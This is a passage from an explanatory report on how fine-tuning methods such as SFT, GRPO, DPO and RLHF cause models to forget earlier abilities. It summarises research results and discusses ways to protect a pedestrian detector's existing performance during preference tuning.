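The formula also implies that if the reward model scores two answers equally, their relative probabilities stay the same. That would protect every daytime image where the reward gives nothing to correct. But the formula assumes that training can set each image's probabilities separately, and a network can't do that because all images pass through the same weights.

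### How one image changes the answer on another

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, by Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), includes a formula for this side effect. For any answer, there is a direction in which changing the weights raises the answer's log-probability fastest, called its gradient. After one small training step that makes a new answer likelier, the log-probability of an old answer changes by approximately

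learning rate × (gradient of the old answer · gradient of the new answer)

The dot is the inner product, which is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, negative if they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero if they are perpendicular. For example, a step that trains a detector to ignore blurred lights at night might also lower its score for a cyclist in sunlight.

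The effect is symmetric because swapping the two answers doesn't change the product. If learning the old answer made the new one more likely, then learning the new one should also make the old one more likely, provided the relationship between them hasn't changed much in between.

### The closest correct solution

This explains how forgetting can happen under any training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT to find out whether one causes more forgetting. They tuned a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They also tuned OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot from camera images, to pick up a can in simulation. For reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

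The researchers then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. A model that learns more of a new task often forgets more, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning and forgetting. Reinforcement learning left scores on these unrelated tests nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but lowered the unrelated scores substantially, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

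Their explanation starts from the fact that a task usually has many correct solutions. Suppose an image shows two people, and a model lists the left one first with probability 0.5, lists the right one first with probability 0.3, and misses one of them with probability 0.2. A reward for finding both people is the same for either complete list. The always-correct model closest to the original keeps the two lists in the same proportion, with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.22. But if the SFT labels always put the right person first, a model that learns to match them has a KL divergence of 1.20, even though it is no more accurate.

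Reinforcement learning tends towards the solution closer to the starting model because it samples the model's own outputs and makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this process reaches the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. They acknowledge that real networks don't generally meet those assumptions.

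They also built a task small enough that they could calculate the closest solution. A simple network learned to classify 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For digits, any label of the right parity was correct, so a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. In one SFT version, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit had the label 1.

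Across about 500 runs per method, including checkpoints saved during training, a quadratic function of the KL divergence on digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The best predictor averaged the log-ratio of old to new probabilities over the original model's outputs. The version used in RLHF, which averages over the tuned model's outputs, explained 93% in the digit experiment.

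Both KL divergence and forgetting tend to grow as training continues, so a correlation between them could be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the KL divergence deliberately, using SFT with labels drawn from the always-correct distribution with the lowest KL divergence. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network already tuned by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting. In this small experiment, at least, the solution the network learned mattered more than the algorithm used to train it.

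The finding is about average forgetting, so it doesn't conflict with *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, which found that KL divergence could not reliably identify which individual items flip.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, but they explain it differently. They tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured how much performance fell on average on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. SFT used correct answers written by a larger model, and GRPO used a verifiable reward. The table shows the results for the larger models in percentage points. A negative loss means performance on the other tasks improved.

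| Model and tuned task | SFT, gain on the task | SFT, loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain on the task | GRPO, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
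| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

This result can seem surprising, because one might expect a model to abandon more of what it knew when it concentrates its probability than when it spreads it. SFT penalises a model for giving low probability to any of the target answers, which encourages it to spread its probability widely. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty encourages the model to concentrate on answers that the ideal model would often give.

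Chen and colleagues used bell curves to show when this intuition fails. The ideal model had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model in training had only one peak, it had to move that peak away from the old knowledge. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9 (on a scale from 0 to 1), its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 with the SFT objective and 0.70 with the reinforcement learning objective. SFT caused slightly less forgetting, which fits the intuition.

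The researchers then gave the model a second peak, much as a large pretrained model might already have some ability related to the new task. For the same gain, the SFT objective lowered the old overlap by 0.12, while the reinforcement learning objective moved the second peak to the new target and left the old peak largely intact. When they put the target further from the second peak, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too. If the analogy holds for perception, tuning should be safer for a model that already finds some pedestrians at night than for one that finds almost none.

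Chen and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to on-policy data, meaning outputs sampled from the model being trained. GRPO caused about as little forgetting without a KL penalty as with one, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, which doesn't compare outputs within a group as GRPO does, learned less than those trained with GRPO but generally also forgot little.

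They found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. The correlation across models, methods and tasks was 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. But they combined tasks whose KL values ranged from below 1 to above 1,000, and estimated each value from only 100 examples. That could hide a stronger relationship within each task. In all six comparisons for which they report KL values, GRPO had the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting.

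Chen and colleagues also applied SFT to correct answers that the original model had written itself, and the models still forgot a lot. After learning general knowledge, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. This result is harder to explain, because *RL's Razor* proves that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to that model, so these answers should have been nearly ideal training data.

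A likely reason is that training went too far. It used at most five sampled answers per question, twice each, and the model may have learned to reproduce those particular answers. Its KL divergence from the original reached 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO, so training a model on its own answers doesn't guarantee that it will stay close to the original. Excessive training still doesn't explain why SFT on the larger model's answers caused less forgetting, even though it moved the model further, to 48.4.

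### Do vision-language models show the same difference?

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tuned a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another, without returning to earlier sets. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model received a verifiable reward, mostly for correct answers and partly for following the required format.

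By the end, SFT scores had fallen by an average of 10.4 points from their best level on each set, compared with 2.3 points for GRPO. Those figures measure losses from a peak reached during tuning. Comparing the final scores with the original model gives a better idea of what it lost:

| | Original | SFT | GRPO | GRPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the seven tuned sets | 49.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
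| ScienceQA, science questions | 90.5 | 76.1 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| PathVQA, medical images | 21.8 | 62.2 | 41.3 | 40.9 |
| MMMU, with reasoning | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| POPE, with reasoning | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE, direct answers | 82.2 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

GRPO finished above the original model on all seven sets, while SFT finished below it on three, even though the model had been trained on them. SFT also lowered scores on MMMU and POPE, which were not among the tuning tasks. Training on all seven sets together reduced these losses but didn't remove them when the model reasoned before answering, so the order of the tasks can't be the only cause.

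The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. SFT used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, and Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduces forgetting in SFT, though the model also learns less. The GRPO model learned much less than the SFT model on PathVQA, so training on that task may have changed it less.

Lai and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is not the main protection against forgetting, because average accuracy on the tuned sets barely changed without it. But without the penalty, training on the last three sets became unstable and needed restarts. The drop on POPE is more relevant to perception. When the model reasoned before answering, its score fell to 74.2, 12.4 points below the original, although its direct answers improved. Chaybouti and colleagues left out the penalty when they tuned Falcon Perception because it did not consistently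 increase reward, but judging the penalty by reward could miss a loss like the one on POPE.

Lai and colleagues instead point out that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when all its sampled answers earn the same reward, whereas SFT keeps pushing the model towards the label. This is probably part of the explanation. But when they removed questions that the model had failed in every preliminary attempt, average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, which suggests that those questions had helped limit forgetting. Some may have become useful once the model improved.

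### SFT on answers from reinforcement learning

Zhang, Dong and colleagues separated the training data from the training method. They cut photographs into nine tiles, shuffled them and taught Qwen2.5-VL to give the correct order, which the original model never managed. They used GRPO and three kinds of SFT: on bare answers, on answers with reasoning written by GPT-4o, and on correct answers with reasoning generated by the GRPO-tuned model. All three SFT versions used the same learning rate. These are the results for the 7B model:

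| | Original | GRPO | SFT, bare answers | SFT, GPT-4o reasoning | SFT, GRPO-generated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaws solved | 0 | 75 | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| RefCOCO, grounding | 90.0 | 89.4 | 32.9 | 52.5 | 81.4 |
| DocVQA, reading documents | 94.4 | 94.4 | 67.1 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| MMStar, general questions | 62.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 | 59.1 | 60.4 |
| POPE, objects in images | 86.2 | 86.0 | 16.3 | 74.1 | 83.1 |

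SFT on GRPO-generated answers solved at least as many jigsaws as the other methods and kept far more grounding ability than the other SFT versions. The training data therefore accounts for much of the difference in forgetting between SFT and GRPO, but not all of it, because GRPO itself still kept 8 points more on RefCOCO.

The original model assigned higher probability to the GRPO-generated reasoning than to GPT-4o's. Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining had already made such text compatible with the model's other knowledge, so learning it causes less interference. But the two datasets also differ in content. The researchers told GPT-4o to write cautious planning notes without revealing the final arrangement, so its reasoning may have been poorly suited to reaching the answer.

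Another experiment also suggests that familiar wording matters. The researchers stopped GRPO after one pass over the data, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of the jigsaws. They paired its reasoning with the correct answers and used the result for SFT on the original 7B model, which then solved 79% of the jigsaws and scored 86.0 on RefCOCO. Most of that reasoning had presumably led to wrong answers, so its quality is unlikely to have protected grounding.

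As with VLGuard, much of the apparent damage from SFT on bare answers may be in how the model answers, since the model's scores on MMStar and POPE are worse than guessing. On grounding requests, it often returned a list of numbers, like a jigsaw solution, instead of a labelled box.

### Can correct labels cause wrong answers?

In that experiment, a new format displaced the old one. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that learning a style can also make a model give the wrong answer, even when every training label is correct.

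Their model is a linear classifier that chooses between two meanings, each of which can be worded in several ways. It adds a score for the meaning to a score for the wording and gives the output with the highest total. For a photograph without a bicycle, it might score "absent" at 1.0 and "present" at 0.8, with no preference among wordings, so it answers correctly. SFT on other photographs then adds 0.5 to the score for one wording of "present" and 0.2 to the score for one wording of "absent". The highest total is now 1.3 for "present" and 1.2 for "absent", so the model incorrectly reports a bicycle.

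In this classifier, SFT and reinforcement learning push the meaning scores in the same direction. But the reward depends only on meaning, so reinforcement learning never creates a stylistic preference if the model starts without one. Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can cause errors on a previously perfect task during an initial period of training. This happens when the inputs for the new task differ on average from a neutral centre and the teacher's favourite style is more dominant for one meaning than for the other. Under the same conditions, reinforcement learning keeps the error on the earlier task at zero.

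The proof assumes exact average updates and fixed input features. In practice, reinforcement learning samples a limited number of answers, so it can reinforce a wording by chance, and tuning also changes the features. The proof shows one way in which correct labels can cause forgetting, but not how much of the forgetting in vision-language models happens this way.

### How far does this carry to human preferences?

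Almost all of these experiments used rewards based on whether the answer was correct. Rewards based on human preferences differ in ways that could remove some of reinforcement learning's protection against forgetting.

A learned reward model can favour a wrong answer, as in the cyclist example. Sampling from the perception model's own outputs doesn't help in that case, because the reward reinforces the error whenever it appears. On-policy training limits unnecessary changes, but it doesn't prevent harmful changes that increase the reward.

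In the analysis by Liang and colleagues, reinforcement learning preserves the model's style only because every correct wording earns the same reward. But people also care about style. If annotators prefer short descriptions to equally accurate long ones, the reward will include that preference, and training will push the model towards shorter descriptions.

DPO usually trains on fixed pairs of answers, many of which come from other models. In their chemistry experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a related method, SimPO, on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and its forgetting resembled that of SFT. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh during training, behaved much like GRPO. These results suggest that learning from rejected answers is not enough to prevent forgetting. But SimPO has no reference model, and its pairs came from outside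 the model, so DPO on a model's own recent outputs may cause less forgetting than SimPO did.

DPO's loss can also fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose the model initially gives the preferred list of boxes a probability of 0.30 and the rejected list 0.20, and training lowers these to 0.15 and 0.02. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62. The total probability of all other lists rises from 0.50 to 0.83, and the loss doesn't depend on whether those lists contain the cyclist.

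Shared weights explain how this can happen. Write g₁ for the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and g₂ for the rejected answer's. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction g₁ − g₂, so the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

g₁ · g₁ − g₁ · g₂

If g₁ · g₁ is 1 and g₁ · g₂ is 1.5, the preferred answer's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so that answer becomes less likely. If g₂ · g₂ is 4, the rejected answer's log-probability changes by 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, so the margin still widens. This is a particular risk when the two answers are nearly the same, such as two lists that differ by one box, because their gradients then tend to point in similar directions.

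Tuning on human preferences does not always cause forgetting. In *P2-DPO*'s control experiment, Qwen2.5-VL's POPE scores were almost unchanged after DPO on people's corrections of another model's answers. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting when rewards are verifiable. With human preferences, it is reasonable to expect the same advantage only if the reward model is accurate and the training uses fresh outputs.

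### Erased or only suppressed?

A model that fails a test after tuning may still contain the information needed to pass it. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied this in language models, where they could control which facts a model had learned.

They trained a small model on facts about invented people in two groups, A and B. For each kind of fact, such as a hometown, group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other half. They then used SFT to teach the model about new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of group A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones. Recall then partly recovered, although the SFT data contained no facts about group A, and later declined slowly.

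All the questions had similar wording, so the first training steps pushed every answer towards group B's half. This shared shift hid the facts about group A without erasing most of them. As the model learned the individual new facts, the shift began to interfere, and training reversed much of it. Changes specific to each fact kept accumulating and caused the slow decline. When the researchers subtracted the average change in output scores across group A's facts, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained.

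They found a similar effect in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model pretrained on real text. After tuning it on new facts, they took the change in each weight matrix and removed the single direction that accounted for most of it. This largely restored the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. In a run on real products, further training never brought back the old facts, but the edit recovered most of them.

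These experiments tested factual recall in text after SFT, with only one pretrained model, so they can't show how much of a detector's loss is recoverable. The distinction still applies to detectors. A lower detection threshold can compensate if tuning lowered all scores by a similar amount, but no single adjustment will recover every missed pedestrian if tuning changed the response to each one differently.

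Evidence suggests that SFT can also change how a model represents text internally, not just its final answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the original and tuned language models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, even though the tuned models had reached similar accuracy on the new task. This doesn't prove that SFT erased the old information, because a changed representation may still contain it.

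The collapse and recovery also mean that a test's result depends on when the test is run. Timing mattered for Luo and colleagues' self-trained LiDAR detectors too, though possibly for other reasons. Testing several checkpoints would show whether a loss is still growing or has begun to reverse.

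## Which methods protect earlier capabilities, and what do they cost?

Stopping the tuning early is the simplest way to limit forgetting, but the model then learns less from the preferences. Researchers have looked for a better trade-off by training on old data again, averaging the old and new weights, penalising changes where the old model did better, and leaving out the preferences that most damage earlier capabilities. Most tests used language models and some used image classifiers. None involved tuning a detector on human preferences, so the results can help the carmaker decide what to try, but the carmaker can't use them to predict how many pedestrians a method would save.

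### Training on old data again

InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned with RLHF in 2022, is a well-known early case of the alignment tax. The tuning made it worse on some public language benchmarks. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the remedy as mixing gradients from the pretraining data into the tuning. At each step, the training program computes one change to the weights that would raise the reward and another that would make pretraining text more likely, then applies a combination of the two. If raising the reward would make the model worse at predicting pretraining text, the two changes partly cancel out.

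Replay requires the old data, which developers who tune someone else's model often don't have. It also adds computation, because the network has to process every replayed example just as it does a new one.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested replaying pretraining data on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small language model whose pretraining data is public. Replay did worse than weight averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much replayed data as RLHF data. They think this is because the replayed text was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

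If that explanation is right, replay should work better for a detector, which learns from far fewer examples. A carmaker that trained its detector on 200,000 labelled daytime images could easily replay 10% of them (20,000) with the ordinary supervised loss. Shayegani and colleagues' safety tuning offers some support, since their model kept its ability to point as long as the training mixture included harmless examples with real coordinates.

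### Averaging the old and new weights

Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations to get the reference model. They had it write several answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best one, trained on that answer and repeated the process. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so a developer who tracked only those questions would have noticed the decline too late.

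Weight averaging sets every weight in the network to

(1 − α) × old weight + α × new weight

If a weight was 0.40 before tuning and 0.60 after, α = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.50. The method needs only a copy of the reference model, with no old data or further training.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, training the model to match its old outputs, and LoRA, which restricts tuning to a small set of added weights. Every method reduced the loss of earlier capabilities but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others across a wide range of settings. They reached a similar conclusion when they compared averaging with a KL penalty during PPO.

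Lin and colleagues argue that averaging works because each model relies on features that sometimes fail, and the averaged model can use both sets. Averaging should therefore help most in parts of the network where the old and new tasks use similar features. In line with this, averaging only the lower layers, which compute more general features, improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They then used a different α for each part of the network, which improved the trade-off further, including on the larger Mistral-7B.

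Finding people by day and finding them at night probably have more features in common than polite conversation and translation do, so the method looks promising for the carmaker. It is also easy to try, because the carmaker can make ten versions with different values of α from a single tuned detector. It can measure each version's night-time recall and daytime losses on images outside the test set, then pick the one that finds the most people at night without exceeding its limit on daytime losses. It would still have to count individual losses, because the averaged detector could miss a pedestrian that both the old and new detectors found. This can happen because a network's outputs don't change linearly with its weights.

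### Copying the old model where it was right

Averaging treats good and bad changes alike. Distillation, which trains a new model to match an old one's outputs, has the same weakness because it also copies the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues developed focal distillation for image classifiers to reduce this problem. The training loss is

classification loss + sum over images of (a + b × c) × distance between old and new outputs

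where c is 1 if the old model classified the image correctly and 0 if it didn't. With their usual settings, a = 1 and b = 5, matching the old outputs counts six times as much on images the old model got right.

They trained the same kind of network twice on ImageNet and measured the NFR from the first version to the second:

| Second version | Error rate | NFR |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 30.29% | 6.44% |
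| Ordinary distillation (a = 1, b = 0) | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Only where the old model was right (a = 0, b = 1) | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| Focal distillation (a = 1, b = 5) | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Too much focus (a = 1, b = 20) | 33.55% | 6.94% |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by only 0.18 points. Distilling only on the images that the old model got right worked less well because, according to Yan and colleagues, the new model needs to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images. Setting b to 20 made both the negative flips and the error rate worse than using no distillation.

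The increase in error can be much larger when the new model would otherwise improve a lot. In another test, the new classifier had a larger network and more training data than the old one. Without distillation, it had an error rate of 23.8% and an NFR of 3.6%. Focal distillation lowered the NFR to 2.3% but raised the error rate to 28.6%, which means about one fewer negative flip and almost five more errors per 100 images. Yan and colleagues say the method increases error slightly, which is true of the first test but not of this one.

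Replacing both the old and new models with groups of 16 networks and averaging each group's outputs lowered the negative flip rate even further, to 1.70%, and the error rate to about 26%. But 16 networks need about 16 times as much computation for each image as one, which would be hard to justify in a car.

### When the update adds new classes

Ricci and colleagues built on focal distillation for classifiers that must learn new classes. After learning a new class, a classifier can mistakenly assign it images that belong to an old one. For example, a classifier trained to recognize cats may start to label some cats as dogs after it is trained on dogs.

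Margin-preserving training adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes during training. Suppose "cat" is an old class and "dog" a new one, and the classifier gives a photograph of a cat a score of 3 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". Without the bonus, the probability of "cat" is 73% and the loss is 0.31. With a bonus of 1.5 for "dog", the probability falls to 38% and the loss rises to 0.97, so training has to raise the score for "cat" further above the score for "dog". When the bonus is removed after training, the old class has a larger safety margin.

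With the bonus alone, the model would learn the new classes poorly. The method therefore applies focal distillation from two models, the old one and another trained normally on all the classes. The second model requires additional training.

Ricci and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, with half the classes old and half new. Half of the test images belong to the new classes, so the error rate on those classes is twice the overall rate minus the rate on the old classes:

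| | Error, old classes | Error, new classes | Error, all classes | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 28.4% | 37.4% | 32.9% | 9.2% |
| Focal distillation | 27.7% | 37.7% | 32.7% | 8.1% |
| Margin-preserving training | 24.7% | 40.8% | 32.8% | 6.1% |

Margin-preserving training cut negative flips by a third and left the overall error rate almost unchanged, but the error rate on new classes rose by about 3.5 points. Ricci and colleagues write that the method doesn't simply sacrifice accuracy on new classes, but the overall error rate doesn't show this increase. The results were similar when they fine-tuned only the last layer of a pretrained network on a smaller dataset, where the negative flip rate fell from 7.1% to 3.3% and the error rate on new classes rose by about 4 points. When the update also brought in a larger network, the increase in errors on new classes almost disappeared.

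The method would suit a carmaker that wants its detector to recognise electric scooters as a new class. It is less useful for preference tuning on night scenes, because pedestrians are already a class and the method has no new class to give a bonus to.

### Pulling a language model back when it gets worse

Focal distillation needs to know whether the old model was right, which is hard to define for an open-ended answer. FlipGuard, which Zhu and colleagues designed for preference tuning of language models, uses a score instead. It works as follows:

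1. During training, the program compares the tuned model with the reference model on each prompt. With PPO, both models answer and the reward model scores the answers. With DPO, the program compares the probabilities that the two models give to the preferred answer in the dataset.
2. If the tuned model's score or log-probability is lower by more than a small margin, the program counts the prompt as a negative flip. Otherwise, training continues as usual.
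3. For each flip, the program adds a term to the loss that makes a target answer more likely. With PPO, the target is the reference model's higher-scoring answer. With DPO, it is the preferred answer in the dataset.

The added term is −γ × log p(target), which is the SFT loss weighted by γ. Most tests set γ to 0.005 or 0.01. During DPO training, the preferred answer tends to become less likely, and this term directly counters that.

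The choice of target limits what FlipGuard can protect. Suppose the reference model finds a cyclist in a night scene, but the annotator prefers a tidier output that omits the cyclist. With DPO, FlipGuard would make the tidier output more likely. With PPO, it would protect the detection only if the reward model scored the output with the cyclist higher.

Zhu and colleagues tested FlipGuard with PPO and DPO on four preference datasets. They used Mistral 7B for the three English datasets and ChatGLM3-6B for CVALUES, which is in Chinese. GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, judged whether each tuned model's answers were better or worse than the reference model's:

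| Dataset and method | Worse, without FlipGuard | Worse, with | Better, without FlipGuard | Better, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, PPO | 26.5% | 24.1% | 32.2% | 36.4% |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 39.9% | 31.9% | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| HH-RLHF, PPO | 24.1% | 20.5% | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| HH-RLHF, DPO | 32.2% | 28.3% | 50.0% | 44.1% |
| Summarization, PPO | 38.2% | 23.0% | 18.6% | 26.0% |
| Summarization, DPO | 48.2% | 23.1% | 27.2% | 56.8% |
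| CVALUES, PPO | 20.1% | 16.1% | 59.7% | 64.9% |
| CVALUES, DPO | 53.6% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 51.4% |

The share of worse answers (which the paper calls the NFR) fell in all eight tests. With PPO on UltraFeedback, for example, it fell from 26.5% to 24.1%, and the share of better answers (the win rate) rose from 32.2% to 36.4%. But with DPO on HH-RLHF, the win rate fell by 5.9 points while the share of worse answers fell by only 3.9, although Zhu and colleagues say the method doesn't sacrifice win rates.

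These rates are not comparable with a detector's NFR, because a flip here means that a judge liked the new answer less, not that a right answer became wrong. Both answers may be correct, with the new one less clearly written, or both may be wrong. A model with a rate of 24% on this measure hasn't necessarily lost more capability than a detector with an NFR of 3%.

To test whether selecting flips matters, Zhu and colleagues also applied the extra term to every prompt. With PPO on UltraFeedback, the share of worse answers was 29.3%, higher than with no protection. With DPO on the same data, it was 32.2%, almost as low as with FlipGuard.

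On academic benchmarks, FlipGuard protected some abilities better than others. After DPO on UltraFeedback, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 39.9% to 5.5%. With FlipGuard, it fell to 24.7%, still a loss of more than a third of the original accuracy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, DPO lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 55.5%, and FlipGuard made almost no difference. FlipGuard checks for flips only on the prompts in the preference data, so any benefit to other abilities is a side effect.

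A version for detectors could use labels instead of a reward model. Training would add an ordinary detection loss for each labelled object that the reference detector finds but the tuned one misses. But if the carmaker ran this check only on its night scenes, the check would still not catch the daytime pedestrians that the tuned detector misses.

### Leaving out risky preferences

In their August 2026 study of language models, Kim and colleagues changed the data instead of the loss. Their method, BALIGN, gives each preference pair a risk score based on three properties:

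- **Reference margin:** how strongly the reference model already favours one answer, measured by the average log-probability per token. If it strongly favours the preferred answer, the pair teaches it little. If it strongly favours the rejected one, training has to change the model a lot. Either way, the risk is higher.
- **Length difference:** how much longer one answer is than the other. A large difference can make training respond to length more than to quality.
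- **Shared vocabulary:** how closely the wording resembles text from the general benchmarks. Kim and colleagues expected pairs with unusual wording to interfere less with existing abilities.

The study tested each property separately by sorting the HH-RLHF pairs by risk, dividing them into five equal groups, and tuning Llama-3.1-8B on each group with DPO. The reference margin mattered most. Tuning on the lowest-risk group lowered general benchmark scores by 0.08 points, compared with 3.48 points for the highest-risk group. The groups were the same size, so the amount of training can't explain the difference. Shared vocabulary had no clear effect on forgetting, but the model learned less from pairs that resembled the benchmarks.

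BALIGN adds up the three risks and keeps the safest 5% of pairs. In the table, "loss" is the fall in the mean benchmark score, and "gain" is the rise in the share of test pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Both are in percentage points.

| Model and preferences | All pairs: loss / gain | Random 5%: loss / gain | BALIGN's 5%: loss / gain |
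|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

BALIGN reduced the loss in all four cases without reducing the gain, but much of the reduction came from training on less data. For Llama on harmlessness, training on a random 5% of the pairs cut the loss from 5.42 to 1.08 points, and BALIGN's selection lowered it to 0.93. The main benefit of BALIGN's selection over the random one in that case was a larger gain. The gain measures only how the model ranks existing answers, so it doesn't show whether the answers it writes got better.

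The selection takes little compute, at most one pass of the reference model over the data, but it requires a sample of text that represents the abilities to keep. Kim and colleagues also varied β, the strength of DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model. Higher values usually preserved more general ability and reduced the gain, and BALIGN kept its advantage over the other selection methods.

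Applying the same scores to a detector could defeat the purpose of the tuning. In a model that writes boxes as tokens, a longer output usually means more boxes. Choosing pairs of similar length would therefore remove many pairs in which one output includes a pedestrian that the other misses. The reference margin has a similar problem, because the pairs on which the reference model strongly favours the wrong output are often the hard cases the carmaker wants to fix. A random 5% would avoid both problems and is an easy first test.

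### Imitating the old model while driving style changes

In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) combined human feedback with an imitation loss to tune a planner for self-driving cars. The planner uses camera images and LiDAR to choose the car's path over the next four seconds. It is not a perception model, because it outputs a path rather than a description of the scene.

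The researchers wanted a more aggressive driving style, such as overtaking a cyclist instead of following behind. They collected 4,489 annotated and manually checked clips of people driving that way. For each scene, the planner produced eight paths, and paths closer to the human driver's received a higher reward. The human feedback in training therefore came from recorded driving, not from people choosing between two outputs.

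To preserve a planner's general abilities, one study kept a frozen copy of the original. The copy produced paths for the same scenes, and an extra loss term trained the new planner to keep assigning those paths high probability. This method requires the original model but not its training data.

They then tested the planner on normal driving. Each error is the average distance from the human driver's path:

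| Normal driving | Before tuning | SFT | Reinforcement learning with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, average of all sampled paths | 1.04 | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| Error, best sampled path | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Diversity of paths | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Reinforcement learning with the imitation loss lowered the average error of the planner's paths but raised the error of the best one. The paths had become more alike, so the set was less likely to include one very close to what the driver did. This is a regression, although Li and colleagues emphasise the lower average error.

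It isn't clear how much the imitation loss helped, because the study varied its weight only on the aggressive-driving test. There, the chosen weight of 0.001 gave almost the same results as no imitation loss. A weight of 0.1 kept path diversity at its original level of 0.36, compared with 0.26 at the chosen weight, but reduced the improvement in average error by about 15%. The higher weight might have protected normal driving better, though the study didn't test this.

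Evaluators rated the tuned planner's path as equal to or better than the original's in style in 75% of comparisons, against 65% for SFT. The researchers chose the 199 clips for this test because the original planner's style was far from the target. Like Rahimi and Alahi's choice of hard scenes, this selection favours the tuned planner.

The imitation loss also used only scenes from the aggressive-driving set. The carmaker could extend it to ordinary daytime images by training the new detector to match the old one's outputs on them. These images wouldn't need labels, but without labels the new detector would also learn to miss the daytime pedestrians that the old one missed.

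### Comparing the methods

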